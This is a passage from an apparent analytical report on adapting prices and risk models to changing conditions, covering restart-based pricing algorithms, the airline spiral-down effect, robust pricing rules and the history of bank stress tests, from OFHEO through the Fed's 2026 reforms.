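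2. It then works in blocks, each about twice as long as the last. Within a block, it charges what the current model says is the best price for each customer.
3. At random points in the block, it runs experiments, setting the price a fixed amount above or below the model's best price on the toss of a coin. Short experiments are common and long ones are rare. Every block also ends with an experiment.
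4. After each experiment, it fits a new model to that experiment's data alone. If the new model fits those data much better than the current one does, the seller discards everything and returns to step 1.
5. If the block ends without a restart, the seller fits the next block's model to all of the block's experiments.

The algorithm uses experiments of different lengths because detecting a change of size δ takes roughly 1/δ² observations. A short experiment can reveal a large jump quickly, while a long one can reveal a small drift. The algorithm restarts only when the current model has become bad enough to cost a significant amount of money, rather than trying to find every change.

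Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most the smaller of

√(s·d·T) and √(d·T) + (d·V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Here s is the number of periods of constant demand, d is the number of customer and product characteristics, and V is the total amount of change. Jiang and Zhao also prove that no pricing method can do better than this, again apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

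The next table gives the values for 10,000 customers, with constants and logarithms left out. If each customer brings in about 1 unit of revenue, a regret of 100 is about 1% of total revenue.

| Demand | One characteristic | Ten characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 100 | 316 |
| Changes suddenly three times | 200 | 632 |
| Changes gradually, with V = 1 | 564 | 1,316 |

These figures show how the cost grows, but they are not forecasts of a firm's losses because they omit the theorem's unspecified constant and its logarithmic factor, which is about 28 for 10,000 customers and one characteristic. With the factor of 28 included, the guaranteed limit on losses from gradual change exceeds the firm's whole revenue. The theorem is more informative about very large sellers. With a million customers, the figure for gradual change falls from 5.6% of revenue to 1.1%, before including the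 constant and the logarithmic factor.

The simulations are more encouraging. Jiang and Zhao compared their algorithm with a change-detection method and a moving-window method, on 10,000 to 400,000 customers. Each of these two methods did about as well as the new algorithm on the kind of change that method was designed for. In the runs with ten characteristics, the new algorithm never restarted when demand was stable, and restarted three times on average when demand changed three times. When demand changed smoothly and there were 10,000 customers, it restarted about ten times.

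The competing methods failed in harder tests. The change-detection method runs its experiments on a fixed schedule, so Jiang and Zhao made demand change in step with it. Every experiment then took place under the same conditions, and the method detected no change. The moving-window method did poorly when demand changed much faster than its settings assumed. These tests are deliberately unfair to the competing methods, and the simulated customers follow the same type of demand model that the new algorithm fits. The results are good evidence that a fixed schedule is risky, but weaker evidence of how the new algorithm would perform in a real shop.

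### Learning from yes or no

Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's October 2026 paper covers a seller who learns only whether each buyer accepted the price. When all buyers are alike, their algorithm searches for the most a buyer will pay by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It then charges slightly less than the bottom of the remaining range.

Suppose the maximum is somewhere between $0 and $100, there are 10,000 buyers, and the maximum can move by $100 in total. The algorithm's settings then give a safety margin of $1. Seven test prices can locate the maximum to within $1. After that, the seller starts the search again whenever a buyer refuses, and after 100 buyers even if nobody has refused.

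The algorithm needs both scheduled restarts and restarts after refusals. With only scheduled restarts, a tiny fall in the maximum price buyers will accept could cause refusals until the next restart. If the algorithm restarted only after refusals, that maximum could rise from $50 to $70 and the seller would keep charging about $49. The regret grows like √(T·V), apart from a logarithmic factor.

A small change in demand can mislead the seller much more when buyers differ, because the seller has to estimate how much each characteristic adds to what a buyer will pay. If demand drifts a little between sales to two almost identical buyers, the seller can mistake the drift for the effect of the slight difference between them. In Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's example, the seller's estimates become very precise but completely wrong, so it charges $0 to someone who would pay $50. The buyer accepts, and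 nothing triggers a restart. They constructed this case by hand and don't show that an actual algorithm would run into it. They propose keeping several sets of estimates, each allowing for a different amount of drift, and experimenting while any of them is still uncertain.

Their method allows the mix of buyers to change in any way, which Jiang and Zhao's does not. But the seller has to know the variation budget in advance, and what a buyer will pay must depend on the recorded characteristics with no random variation. The two papers also measure regret against different benchmarks. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam compare the seller with one who knows the most each buyer will pay, while Jiang and Zhao compare the seller with one who knows only average demand at each price. The lower regret in the October paper therefore doesn't mean that its algorithm is better.

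### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees depend on a long series of small sales. A seller with 10,000 customers can afford to misprice sales to a few hundred of them because the rest make up for it. A company that makes a single large purchase has to buy while it is still learning, and it has no later purchases to make up for a mistake.

Jiang and Zhao assume the seller knows a range of prices that always contains the best one. Their simulations used prices from 0.1 to 10. If a shock pushes the best price outside the range, the algorithm will never try that price, however often it restarts. They also assume the noise has tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution. The fall in the May oil contract in April 2020, about 22 times a typical daily move, would be practically impossible under that assumption.

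The algorithm also needs to see the result of each sale before it sets later prices. A shop can do this, but an iBuyer waits months to resell a house, and a lender waits years to learn who defaults. Finally, the firm has to set prices it believes are wrong. This costs a shop little if it changes a price by 50 cents. An iBuyer would have to bid above its own estimate of the best price about half the time during experiments, and would own the houses whose sellers accepted.

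### When updating makes the prices worse

Adaptation can also go wrong when the firm's own decisions shape the data. Airlines call one version of this the spiral-down effect. Some passengers would pay the full fare but take a cheap seat if one is available. If the airline offers more cheap seats, it sells fewer full-fare ones. Its forecast of full-fare demand then falls, so next time it reserves fewer seats for full-fare passengers and sells even more seats cheaply.

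*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) simulates a 100-seat flight with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 people want only the cheap fare, 50 would take either, and 50 want only the full fare. They book in that order. The airline's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes that 75 people want each fare, so the airline reserves 70 seats for the full fare when the best number is 95.

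With the airline's original 70 protected seats, the flight earns about 91 on average, about 6% less than the roughly 96 it would earn at the best level. This is a modest loss for a model that is wrong about a third of the customers. But when the airline updated its protection level using its own full-fare sales, the level fell towards zero in every simulated history. A flight with no protected seats earns only about 71, so updating eventually cost the airline about 26% of its possible revenue.

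Part of the problem is that sales records leave out the people an airline turned away, which *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) still lists as a complication in airline forecasting. But the spiral can happen even if the airline counts those people, because the flexible passengers who bought cheap seats are still missing from the full-fare figures. The published version of the work, *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006), traces the effect to incorrect assumptions about how customers behave. Updating faster doesn't correct those assumptions and may only bring the losses sooner.

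Similarly, a shop that runs out of an item records low sales, orders less and runs out again. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reproduces this with ordinary exponential smoothing, but calls the result unrealistic because any stock manager would correct the forecast. A system that orders and prices on its own doesn't have that protection unless someone builds it in.

Even a correct forecast can reduce revenue if the rule that uses it is flawed. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) simulated flights with unexpectedly high or low demand and then gave the system the true demand. Under one of Belobaba's extensions of Littlewood's rule, correcting the forecast for unexpectedly high demand lowered revenue, because the airline held back too many seats and some stayed empty. With a modified rule, correcting the forecast raised revenue whether demand was higher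 or lower than expected.

Another danger is that the system stops experimenting. Suppose a shop faces demand of 100 − p and charges 50 every day, the price that maximizes revenue. Customers then become more sensitive to price, and demand changes to 150 − 2p. The shop still sells 50 units at 50, so its sales records look the same as before. But the best price is now 37.50, and the shop is earning 11% less revenue than it could. No detector that monitors sales would raise an alarm, and refitting the model every hour would not help, because all the data come from one price.

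A pricing policy that always charges the price that looks best on its latest estimates can get stuck in this way. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) call this incomplete learning and show that certain variants of the policy avoid it. But experiments cost money, so even a seller who plans perfectly may not run many. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999) finds that under the best policy, the seller either experiments heavily and follows changes in demand well, or experiments moderately, follows them poorly and eventually gets stuck using only some of the possible prices.

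The remaining danger is that a system treats a temporary shock as permanent, as the fast model did in the smoothing example. An airline that had fully adjusted its seat protection to the pandemic would have sold too many cheap seats when business travellers came back. Zillow may have made a similar mistake in 2021, when it kept its offers at the raised level as price growth slowed.

### Slow models lose money too

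The risks of fast adaptation have to be weighed against the risks of not updating. Models of loan default fitted to the good years before 2007 missed many of the losses that followed. On LendingClub's loans, a model that was never updated ranked borrowers less accurately than one retrained every year. In the spiral-down example, the problem was a particular wrong model, and an airline that modelled its flexible passengers correctly could benefit from updating.

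Some of the best evidence for adaptation comes from a supermarket chain. In *Data-driven Dynamic Pricing and Ordering with Perishable Inventory in a Changing Environment*, Keskin, Li and Song (2019) designed policies that set prices and order fresh stock while learning how demand changes. On the chain's data, these policies significantly outperformed the chain's actual decisions. The test used past data rather than a live trial, so the result depends on estimates of what shoppers would have bought at prices the chain didn't charge. The chain's managers may also have had goals other than profit on those products.

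A supermarket is close to ideal for fast adaptation because it makes many small sales, sees the results within a day and can change a price the next morning. Opendoor's daily recalibration, by contrast, could not help with the thousands of houses it already owned in 2022.

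## Can a price be chosen that holds up when the demand model is wrong?

Robust pricing is an alternative to detection and adaptation, which both take time to learn what the market has become. The firm picks a price that does tolerably well under many different demand models. It then loses less while its own model is wrong, but usually earns less when that model is right.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colours match. Most people prefer the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. No single estimate of the mix can justify this, because they would have to believe that red and black each make up less than half of the second urn.

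The first urn involves risk, because the player knows the probabilities. The second involves ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability model is right. A shop with years of stable sales faces mostly risk, but if its customers may have changed last month, it faces ambiguity too.

The decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a standard rule for such choices in 1989. A person considers a set C of probability models and judges each option f by its worst expected utility:

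value of f = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If a player thinks that between 40 and 60 of the balls in the second urn are red, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn. But a player who tosses a coin to choose the colour wins half the time whatever the mix, which raises the worst case to $50. Choosing prices at random raises a seller's worst case in the same way.

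### Rules for choosing a robust price

The shop from the earlier example has no costs and sells a − p units at price p. It estimates that a is 100, but a could be anything from 60 to 140. The table shows the best price under three rules. Regret is again the revenue lost by not knowing the true demand.

| Rule | Price | Lowest revenue | Largest regret | Smallest share of the best revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
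| Highest worst-case revenue | 30 | 900 | 1,600 | 67% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 50 | 500 | 400 | 56% |
| Largest worst-case share | 42 | 756 | 784 | 84% |

The first rule sets a price suited only to the weak market and gives up 1,600 a day in the strong one. The regret rule keeps the usual price of 50, because the shop would lose the same amount by being wrong in either direction. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) traces the first rule to the statistician Abraham Wald and the second to Leonard Savage, and notes that prices chosen for regret or share may do poorly on worst-case revenue.

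The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted another rule from robust control, a branch of engineering. It needs no fixed range. The firm starts from a reference model P and chooses the price that maximises

min over Q of { E_Q[revenue] + θ · R(Q‖P) }

Q can be any alternative model. R is relative entropy, the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that appears in Lorden's bound on detection delay, so it measures how easily data would distinguish Q from P. Because of the penalty, a distant model affects the firm's price only if it would do great damage. A smaller θ makes the firm more cautious. Suppose the shop's reference model is that a follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and θ is 800. The penalty for a model with mean m is then (m − 100)², and the best price is 40. At that price the worst model has a mean of 80, for which 40 is also the ideal price.

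Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate this approach to Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Lim and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Relative Entropy, Exponential Utility, and Robust Dynamic Pricing*, apply it to a firm that changes the price of one product over time. They prove that the firm should set the same prices as one that trusts its model completely but has a type of risk aversion economists call exponential utility. In the example, a risk-averse shop of this type would also charge 40. The method therefore makes a firm more careful, but it adds no information about how the market might change.

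### A buyner about whom the seller knows almost nothing

*Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) studies a seller with one item and one buyer. The seller knows only that the most the buyer will pay, v, is between 0 and 1. The seller names a price p, and the buyer accepts if v is at least p.

Maximising worst-case revenue does not help here, because the worst case is zero revenue at every price. Any price above zero might exceed v and earn nothing, and a price of zero earns nothing either.

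Prices do differ in their worst-case regret. If the buyer's value v is just below the price p, the seller loses a sale worth almost p. If v is 1, the seller misses out on 1 − p. The larger of these two losses is smallest at a price of 1/2, where it is 1/2.

A random price does better. The seller draws a price between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1 with density 1/p, so that lower prices are likelier. If v is at least 1/e, the expected revenue is

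∫ p · (1/p) dp, from 1/e to v, = v − 1/e

The expected regret is exactly 1/e if v is at least 1/e. If v is below 1/e, the buyer never buys and the regret is only v.

In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) proves that no seller can guarantee regret below 1/e. Suppose the buyer's value v varies so that the buyer accepts price p with probability 1/(e·p), for any p between 1/e and 1. Each of those prices earns 1/e on average, and lower prices earn less. The average v is 2/e, so every pricing method has an average regret of at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e.

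For a painting worth up to $1,000 to the buyer, the random price averages $632 and cuts the largest expected regret from $500 to $368. But the $368 is an average over possible draws. A seller who draws $950 for a buyer willing to pay $940 loses the whole $940, more than a fixed price of $500 could ever lose. The calculation also assumes a single offer. Buyers who could come back for a new draw would wait for a lower price.

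Knowing more about the range of possible values can help surprisingly little. Under the formulas in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023), the limit is still $368 if the seller knows the painting is worth at least $100. It falls to $347 with a minimum of $500 and to $179 with a minimum of $800. The seller could instead choose random prices that guarantee the largest possible share of v, which is 30%, 59% and 82% in the three cases. Hartline prefers to measure this share when values could be of any size, because the largest regret comes from the buyers with the highest values.

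### What caution costs an airline

Perakis and Roels (2007), in *Robust Controls for Network Revenue Management*, provide the kind of calculation missing from Vinod's proposal for airlines. They assume the airline knows only a range of demand for each fare. They simulated bookings under the worst-case rule and the regret rule, and compared the average revenue from each with that from a standard method, one of Belobaba's extensions of Littlewood's rule. The single flight in the table has four fares, from $520 to $1,050.

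| Simulation | Regret rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| One flight, 120 seats, accurate forecast | −0.4% | −1.8% |
| Same flight, demand for all fares rises and falls together | +0.5% | −2.7% |
| 120 seats, forecast ignores customers turned away | +0.5% | −1.6% |
| 80 seats, forecast ignores customers turned away | +4.6% | −6.8% |
| 150 seats, forecast ignores customers turned away | −1.2% | −0.1% |
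| Real airline network, 517 itineraries | −1.7% | −17% |

The regret rule costs little when the forecast is good, and the differences of half a percent or less are within the simulation's margin of error. It clearly gains only on the crowded 80-seat flight, where the sales records leave out the most customers. The worst-case rule earns less in every row because it assumes the lowest demand at every fare and so reserves too few seats for passengers who pay more. The airline could avoid some of the 17% loss by choosing the plan with the highest average among the many seating plans that share the same worst case, since their averages differ widely.

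These simulations test flawed data and linked demands, not a sudden change in the market. Newer experiments also mostly measure how much revenue a seller gives up by being cautious. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) finds that robust prices earned close to the best possible revenue across a wide range of settings. In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a seller with very uncertain estimates could make its results much less sensitive to errors in those estimates while giving up almost no expected revenue. More data removed this sensitivity, but not the sensitivity to a wrong assumption about how demand varies around its average. Both experiments simulate normally distributed demand.

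### Demand close to the data

Many researchers assume that true demand is close to a model fitted to data, rather than anywhere within a range. Bergemann and Schlag (2005), in *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, worked out prices that minimise regret in this case. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which in pricing is the area between two demand curves:

d = ∫ |S(x) − S₀(x)| dx

S(x) is the share of customers who would pay at least x, and S₀(x) is that share according to the data. The seller allows for every demand curve with d no larger than a limit r.

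Suppose a shop has 100 customers whose maximum prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100, so at price p it sells 100 − p units. A small change in demand does the most damage when maximum prices just above the shop's price fall just below it. The table shows the fixed price with the highest worst-case revenue for each limit on the change.

| Limit r | Robust price | Revenue if the data are right | Worst case at robust price | Worst case at $50 |
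|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $0.50 | $45 | $2,475 | $2,025 | $2,000 |
| $2 | $40 | $2,400 | $1,600 | $1,500 |
| $4.50 | $35 | $2,275 | $1,225 | $1,000 |
| $12.50 | $25 | $1,875 | $625 | $0 |

With a limit of $0.50, the shop gives up $25 to raise its worst case by $25. With a limit of $12.50, it gives up a quarter of its normal revenue to be sure of earning anything. Once the limit reaches $50, the worst case is that nobody will pay anything, so the rule is as useless as it was for the unknown buyer.

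The worst case is also odd. If every customer's maximum falls by $2, the distance is about $2, but a price of $50 earns $2,400, compared with $2,320 for the robust price of $40. The robust price earns more only if the maximums fall by more than $10.

### How large should the set of models be?

*From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) points out that a set that is too small leaves the seller exposed, while one that is too large makes the seller overcautious. Sizing the set from past data can bring back the original problem. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026), a method for retailers, allows demand to vary within an interval that can come from the standard error of the estimate. But the standard error shrinks as old sales accumulate, so a shop with a longer sales history would allow for less change in demand.

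For example, suppose an airline sells seats at $400 and $100, can always fill spare seats at $100, and has seen demand for the $400 seats range from 40 to 80. Protecting one seat too many for $400 customers costs $100, and protecting one too few costs $300. The regret rule therefore protects 70 seats, three-quarters of the way up the range, which limits regret to $3,000. If demand for the $400 seats then falls to 20, regret rises to $5,000, above the guaranteed limit.

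If the airline had allowed for demand anywhere from 0 to 80, it would have protected 60 seats and earned $1,000 more per flight in the slump. In normal times, with demand averaging 60 and a standard deviation of 15, it would have earned about $490 less per flight, or 1.6%. The wider range raises average earnings only if the slump affects more than about one flight in three.

Ma and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice of size. The seller sets a revenue target τ and looks for the prices with the smallest k for which

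expected revenue ≥ τ − k·d

under every possible distribution of customers, where d is again the distance from the data. In their experiments, this method earned more than the worst-case method when most buyers valued the product little or when plentiful data left little ambiguity, and less otherwise. But someone still has to choose the target, and the distance still starts from the old data. Ma and colleagues also show that under a certain condition linking the target and the size of the set, the two methods give the same prices.

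A seller can also rely on less information. Cohen, Perakis and Pindyck, in *Pricing with Limited Knowledge of Demand*, propose that a firm estimate only the highest price at which it would still sell something, then price as if demand were a straight line. If that price is $100 and each unit costs $20, the firm charges $60. They find that this should earn close to the maximum possible profit for many common demand curves. The method protects against a wrong guess about the curve's shape, but the firm can still set the wrong price if the highest price changes.

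Another compromise is to trust a prediction only partly. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) studies a seller who receives a signal of what a buyer will pay, which may be wrong. The seller fixes how well it must do if the signal is right, then works out how much revenue it can still guarantee if the signal is wrong.

There are good reasons to consider a larger set of demand models than the standard error implies. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would confuse two models. A firm can keep every model that its data could not reliably rule out. If its CUSUM takes eight months to detect a shift of one standard deviation, the firm should allow for a shift of that size today. This covers shifts that may already have happened unnoticed, but not a larger shift next year.

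A firm can widen the set further by including different kinds of model. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) recommends testing prices against several plausible models of how customers choose, since a price always looks best under the model that produced it. According to a survey by Goensch (2017), firms in new or unstable businesses often rely on expert judgement for the range. Records from other places and periods can help too, as the Massachusetts homeowner data could have helped mortgage lenders before 2007. A firm can also add severe scenarios without estimating their probability.

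### When the cautious choice is not to trade

Too much caution leads a shop to set its prices too low, but it can stop a house buyer from buying anything. Suppose an iBuyer's plausible models put the expected resale price of a house, after costs, between $285,000 and $315,000, and the owner wants $295,000. In the worst case, buying loses $10,000 and refusing loses nothing, so a company following the worst-case rule refuses. If the models disagree this much about every house, the company will buy only from owners who will accept the lowest estimate or less, which is $285,000 in this example.

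Under the regret rule, the company buys the house, because a mistaken purchase costs $10,000 and a mistaken refusal misses a profit of $20,000. But the same error would probably affect every house. If the most pessimistic model were right, a company with 9,790 homes, the number Zillow owned in September 2021, would lose about $98 million. The regret rule treats a missed profit as equally bad as a loss of the same size, which is wrong for a company that the loss could bankrupt.

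*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule with a stricter standard, under which one option is better than another only if it is better under every model. Neither supports buying the house at $295,000. If the company already owns the house and can sell it immediately for $290,000, selling is better under the worst-case rule because waiting might bring only $285,000. Under the stricter standard, neither choice is better, so an automated system would need a default, and holding the house by default would keep the company exposed to a falling market.

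## What do stress tests add to models fitted to history?

A house buyer that judges every purchase by its most pessimistic model may never buy anything. Regulators let banks take risks in uncertain markets as long as the banks have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive a bad period. This requires an estimate of what a bad period would cost, which can come from recent data, an earlier crisis or a hypothetical one.

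### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $2 million, it should lose more than $2 million on 1% of days, or two or three trading days a year. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, often the worst 2.5%. For a loss L,

VaR at 99% = the x for which P(L > x) = 1%

Expected shortfall at 97.5% = the average of L over the worst 2.5% of outcomes

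VaR does not measure how bad the worst days are. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $2 million even if one loses $3 million on its worst days and the other loses $30 million. Expected shortfall is much higher for the second.

Both measures depend on the period the data come from. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares, assumes that daily price changes follow a normal distribution, and estimates their standard deviation from the last 250 trading days. In a calm year the estimate is 0.5%, so the VaR is 2.33 × 0.5% × $100 million, or $1.16 million. Then a crisis begins and the true standard deviation jumps to 2%.

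| Crisis days among the last 250 | Estimated standard deviation | VaR at 99% | Actual chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | $1.16 million | 28% |
| 10 | 0.63% | $1.47 million | 23% |
| 50 | 1% | $2.33 million | 12% |
| 250 | 2% | $4.65 million | 1% |

Expected shortfall would have been no better, at $1.17 million just before the crisis. Both figures would be even further off if large price changes were more common than the normal distribution implies.

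Using VaR to limit positions can add to losses. A bank with a VaR limit of $1.16 million can hold $100 million of shares before the crisis, but only $50 million 50 days into it. It has to sell half its shares in a turbulent market, probably at poor prices.

### Borrowing data from an earlier crisis

In 2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, added a second figure called stressed VaR. The bank applies the same model to its current portfolio but fits it to a year of severe stress. The bank has to hold capital against both figures. In the example, stressed VaR is $4.65 million from the start. The committee later decided to replace both figures with a single measure, expected shortfall, which is also fitted to a period of stress.

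This removes the detection delay, because the bank prepares for a crisis before there is any sign of one. But in calm years the bank holds several times as much capital as recent data would justify. The method also assumes that the next crisis will affect the same assets in a similar way. It would not have helped with the negative oil price of April 2020, which is impossible under Black's formula at any volatility.

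### How a scenario test works

A scenario test doesn't require the next crisis to resemble any year on record. The best-known example is the annual test of large American banks by the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its main steps, which the Federal Reserve (2026) describes in its background to the latest test, lead from a scenario to a capital ratio:

1. The Fed writes a scenario. In the 2026 version, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).
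2. Banks report what they own and whom they have lent to.
3. The Fed's models estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters of the scenario. A mortgage model, for example, works out how many borrowers would default if house prices followed the path in the scenario.
4. The Fed subtracts the losses, adds the income and calculates each bank's capital ratio, which is its capital as a percentage of its assets, weighted by risk.
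5. The fall in the ratio normally determines the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold.

The buffer equals the largest fall in the ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio would fall by 3 percentage points and its dividends are worth 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5%. Adding the basic requirement of 4.5% brings the total to 8%, or $8 billion for a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

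In June 2026, all 32 banks passed the Fed's stress test. They would lose $708 billion in the scenario, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the mild result to the scenario's higher interest rates rather than to better loans. The result therefore depends heavily on details, such as interest rates, that get less attention than the fall in house prices.

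The scenario replaces only the forecast of the economy. The models in step 3 are still fitted to past data, so they can go out of date.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Before 2008, the United States had tried only once to base capital requirements on a regulator's stress test. The test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that bought or guaranteed mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade developing it.

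The test came into force in 2002. That year, the economists Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag concluded that a company able to meet the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. In each of the 24 quarters the test was in force, both companies reported far more capital than it required. In September 2008, the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

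Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The test required enough capital to last through a ten-year scenario of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. OFHEO, their regulator, based the scenario's house prices on Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993, so prices fell 11% from their peak, compared with almost 18% nationally after 2006.

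Frame and colleagues criticise the timing of the milder fall in house prices. Prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before starting to fall, even though new mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. Frame and colleagues don't consider the mildness a flaw in itself, because a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth.

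OFHEO also never updated its default model, which it had fitted to loans made between 1979 and 1997. In data from before 2000, borrowers with a loan of more than 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from the seven years to the end of 2008, the ratio was 16. Kiefer and Mayock found the same kind of instability in mortgages generally.

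Even when given the actual path of house prices, OFHEO's model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The true rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Re-estimating the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data roughly halved the errors after 2006. Adding local unemployment and county house prices reduced them further, but credit scores and loan documentation made little difference.

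The table shows how each version would have affected capital. Whatever the test result, the companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed.

| Default model | Projected loss in autumn 2008, OFHEO's scenario | When the loss first exceeds 0.45%, OFHEO's scenario | When it exceeds 0.45%, actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
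| Updated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Updated, with more variables | 3.7% | Late 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The companies lost $181 billion on their guarantees of family home mortgages between 2008 and 2010, about 3.5% of the $5.2 trillion of mortgages they held or guaranteed. The comparison is rough because the loss covers more kinds of mortgage than the table does, but the original model was clearly far too optimistic.

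With the best model and the actual house prices, the warning would have come two years before the collapse. A regulator in 2006 could not have known those prices but could have chosen a similar scenario. Frame and colleagues also picked the extra variables with hindsight and dated each default back to the last payment, before anyone could know the loan would end in foreclosure. This may make the updated models look somewhat faster than they would have been.

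Every version of the test was also flawed because it assumed that the companies would do no new business, and so covered only the loans they already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. According to the improved test, the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002, a government audit office had advised against including new business because any assumption about it would be speculative.

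### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a firm starts with an outcome that would ruin it, works out what events would produce that outcome, and then asks whether those events could happen. This way, the firm doesn't have to choose a scenario first.

A customer of Interactive Brokers could buy three 1,000-barrel oil contracts at $2.50 a barrel with a deposit of $8,462.50. If the price fell by $2.82, to −$0.32, the loss would use up the deposit. A reverse stress test, which starts from a loss and works back to what could cause it, would have forced the broker to consider that price, which its software treated as an error.

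The same method works for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their minimum capital was 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed, and they charged about 0.2% a year for the guarantee, so over two years they could absorb losses of about 0.85%. If each default cost 40% of the loan, a default rate of about 2.1% would have exhausted that capacity. This rough estimate ignores mortgage insurance and running costs, but the actual default rate soon reached that level.

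Someone still has to decide whether the ruinous event is plausible. In 2006, a manager could have dismissed a 2.1% default rate as implausible because it was four times the model's forecast.

### Do stress tests improve decisions?

In February 2009, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banks. Frame and colleagues note that the test was widely considered credible and reduced uncertainty about the banks' strength. But the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere. That promise may have restored confidence as much as the test's loss estimates did.

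A bad test can make decisions worse if people trust it. OFHEO's test reassured the public for six years. The law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Frame and colleagues argue that this requirement made the test cumbersome to change, turned it into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks that the model missed. They don't show that the companies did so on a large scale. The companies did buy more loans with little documentation, but including documentation in the model barely improved its forecasts, so this kind of gaming probably explains little of the failure.

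Politics also discouraged updates. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

The same argument about publication is now under way at the Fed, which has begun inviting public comment on its models. In February 2026, it froze banks' buffers until 2027 to consider the comments first. Fed governor Michael Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), saying that the comment process would make the tests stagnate and that the frozen buffers were already outdated. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that another governor acknowledged that banks might adjust their balance sheets to suit a scenario published in advance.

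Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, responded to such concerns by saying that comments help the Fed find faults in its models. The OFHEO case shows that a fully public model can stay wrong for years. However, the Fed doesn't rely on Congress for its budget, so it should find unpopular changes easier to make than OFHEO did.

Critics also complain that scenarios copy the last crisis. OFHEO copied its scenario from a regional crash in the 1980s. Unemployment in the Fed's 2026 scenario peaks at the same level as in the recession that followed the 2008 crisis, which is lower than the nearly 15% reached in April 2020. The governor who warned about balance sheets also urged the Fed to explore a wider range of shocks.

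### The rules at the end of 2026

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that on 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 adds in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the larger loss will count.

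Averaging makes planning easier for banks, but it slows the response to a real change. If a bank's test result rises from 3% to 6% and stays there, its buffer is only 4.5% in the first year.

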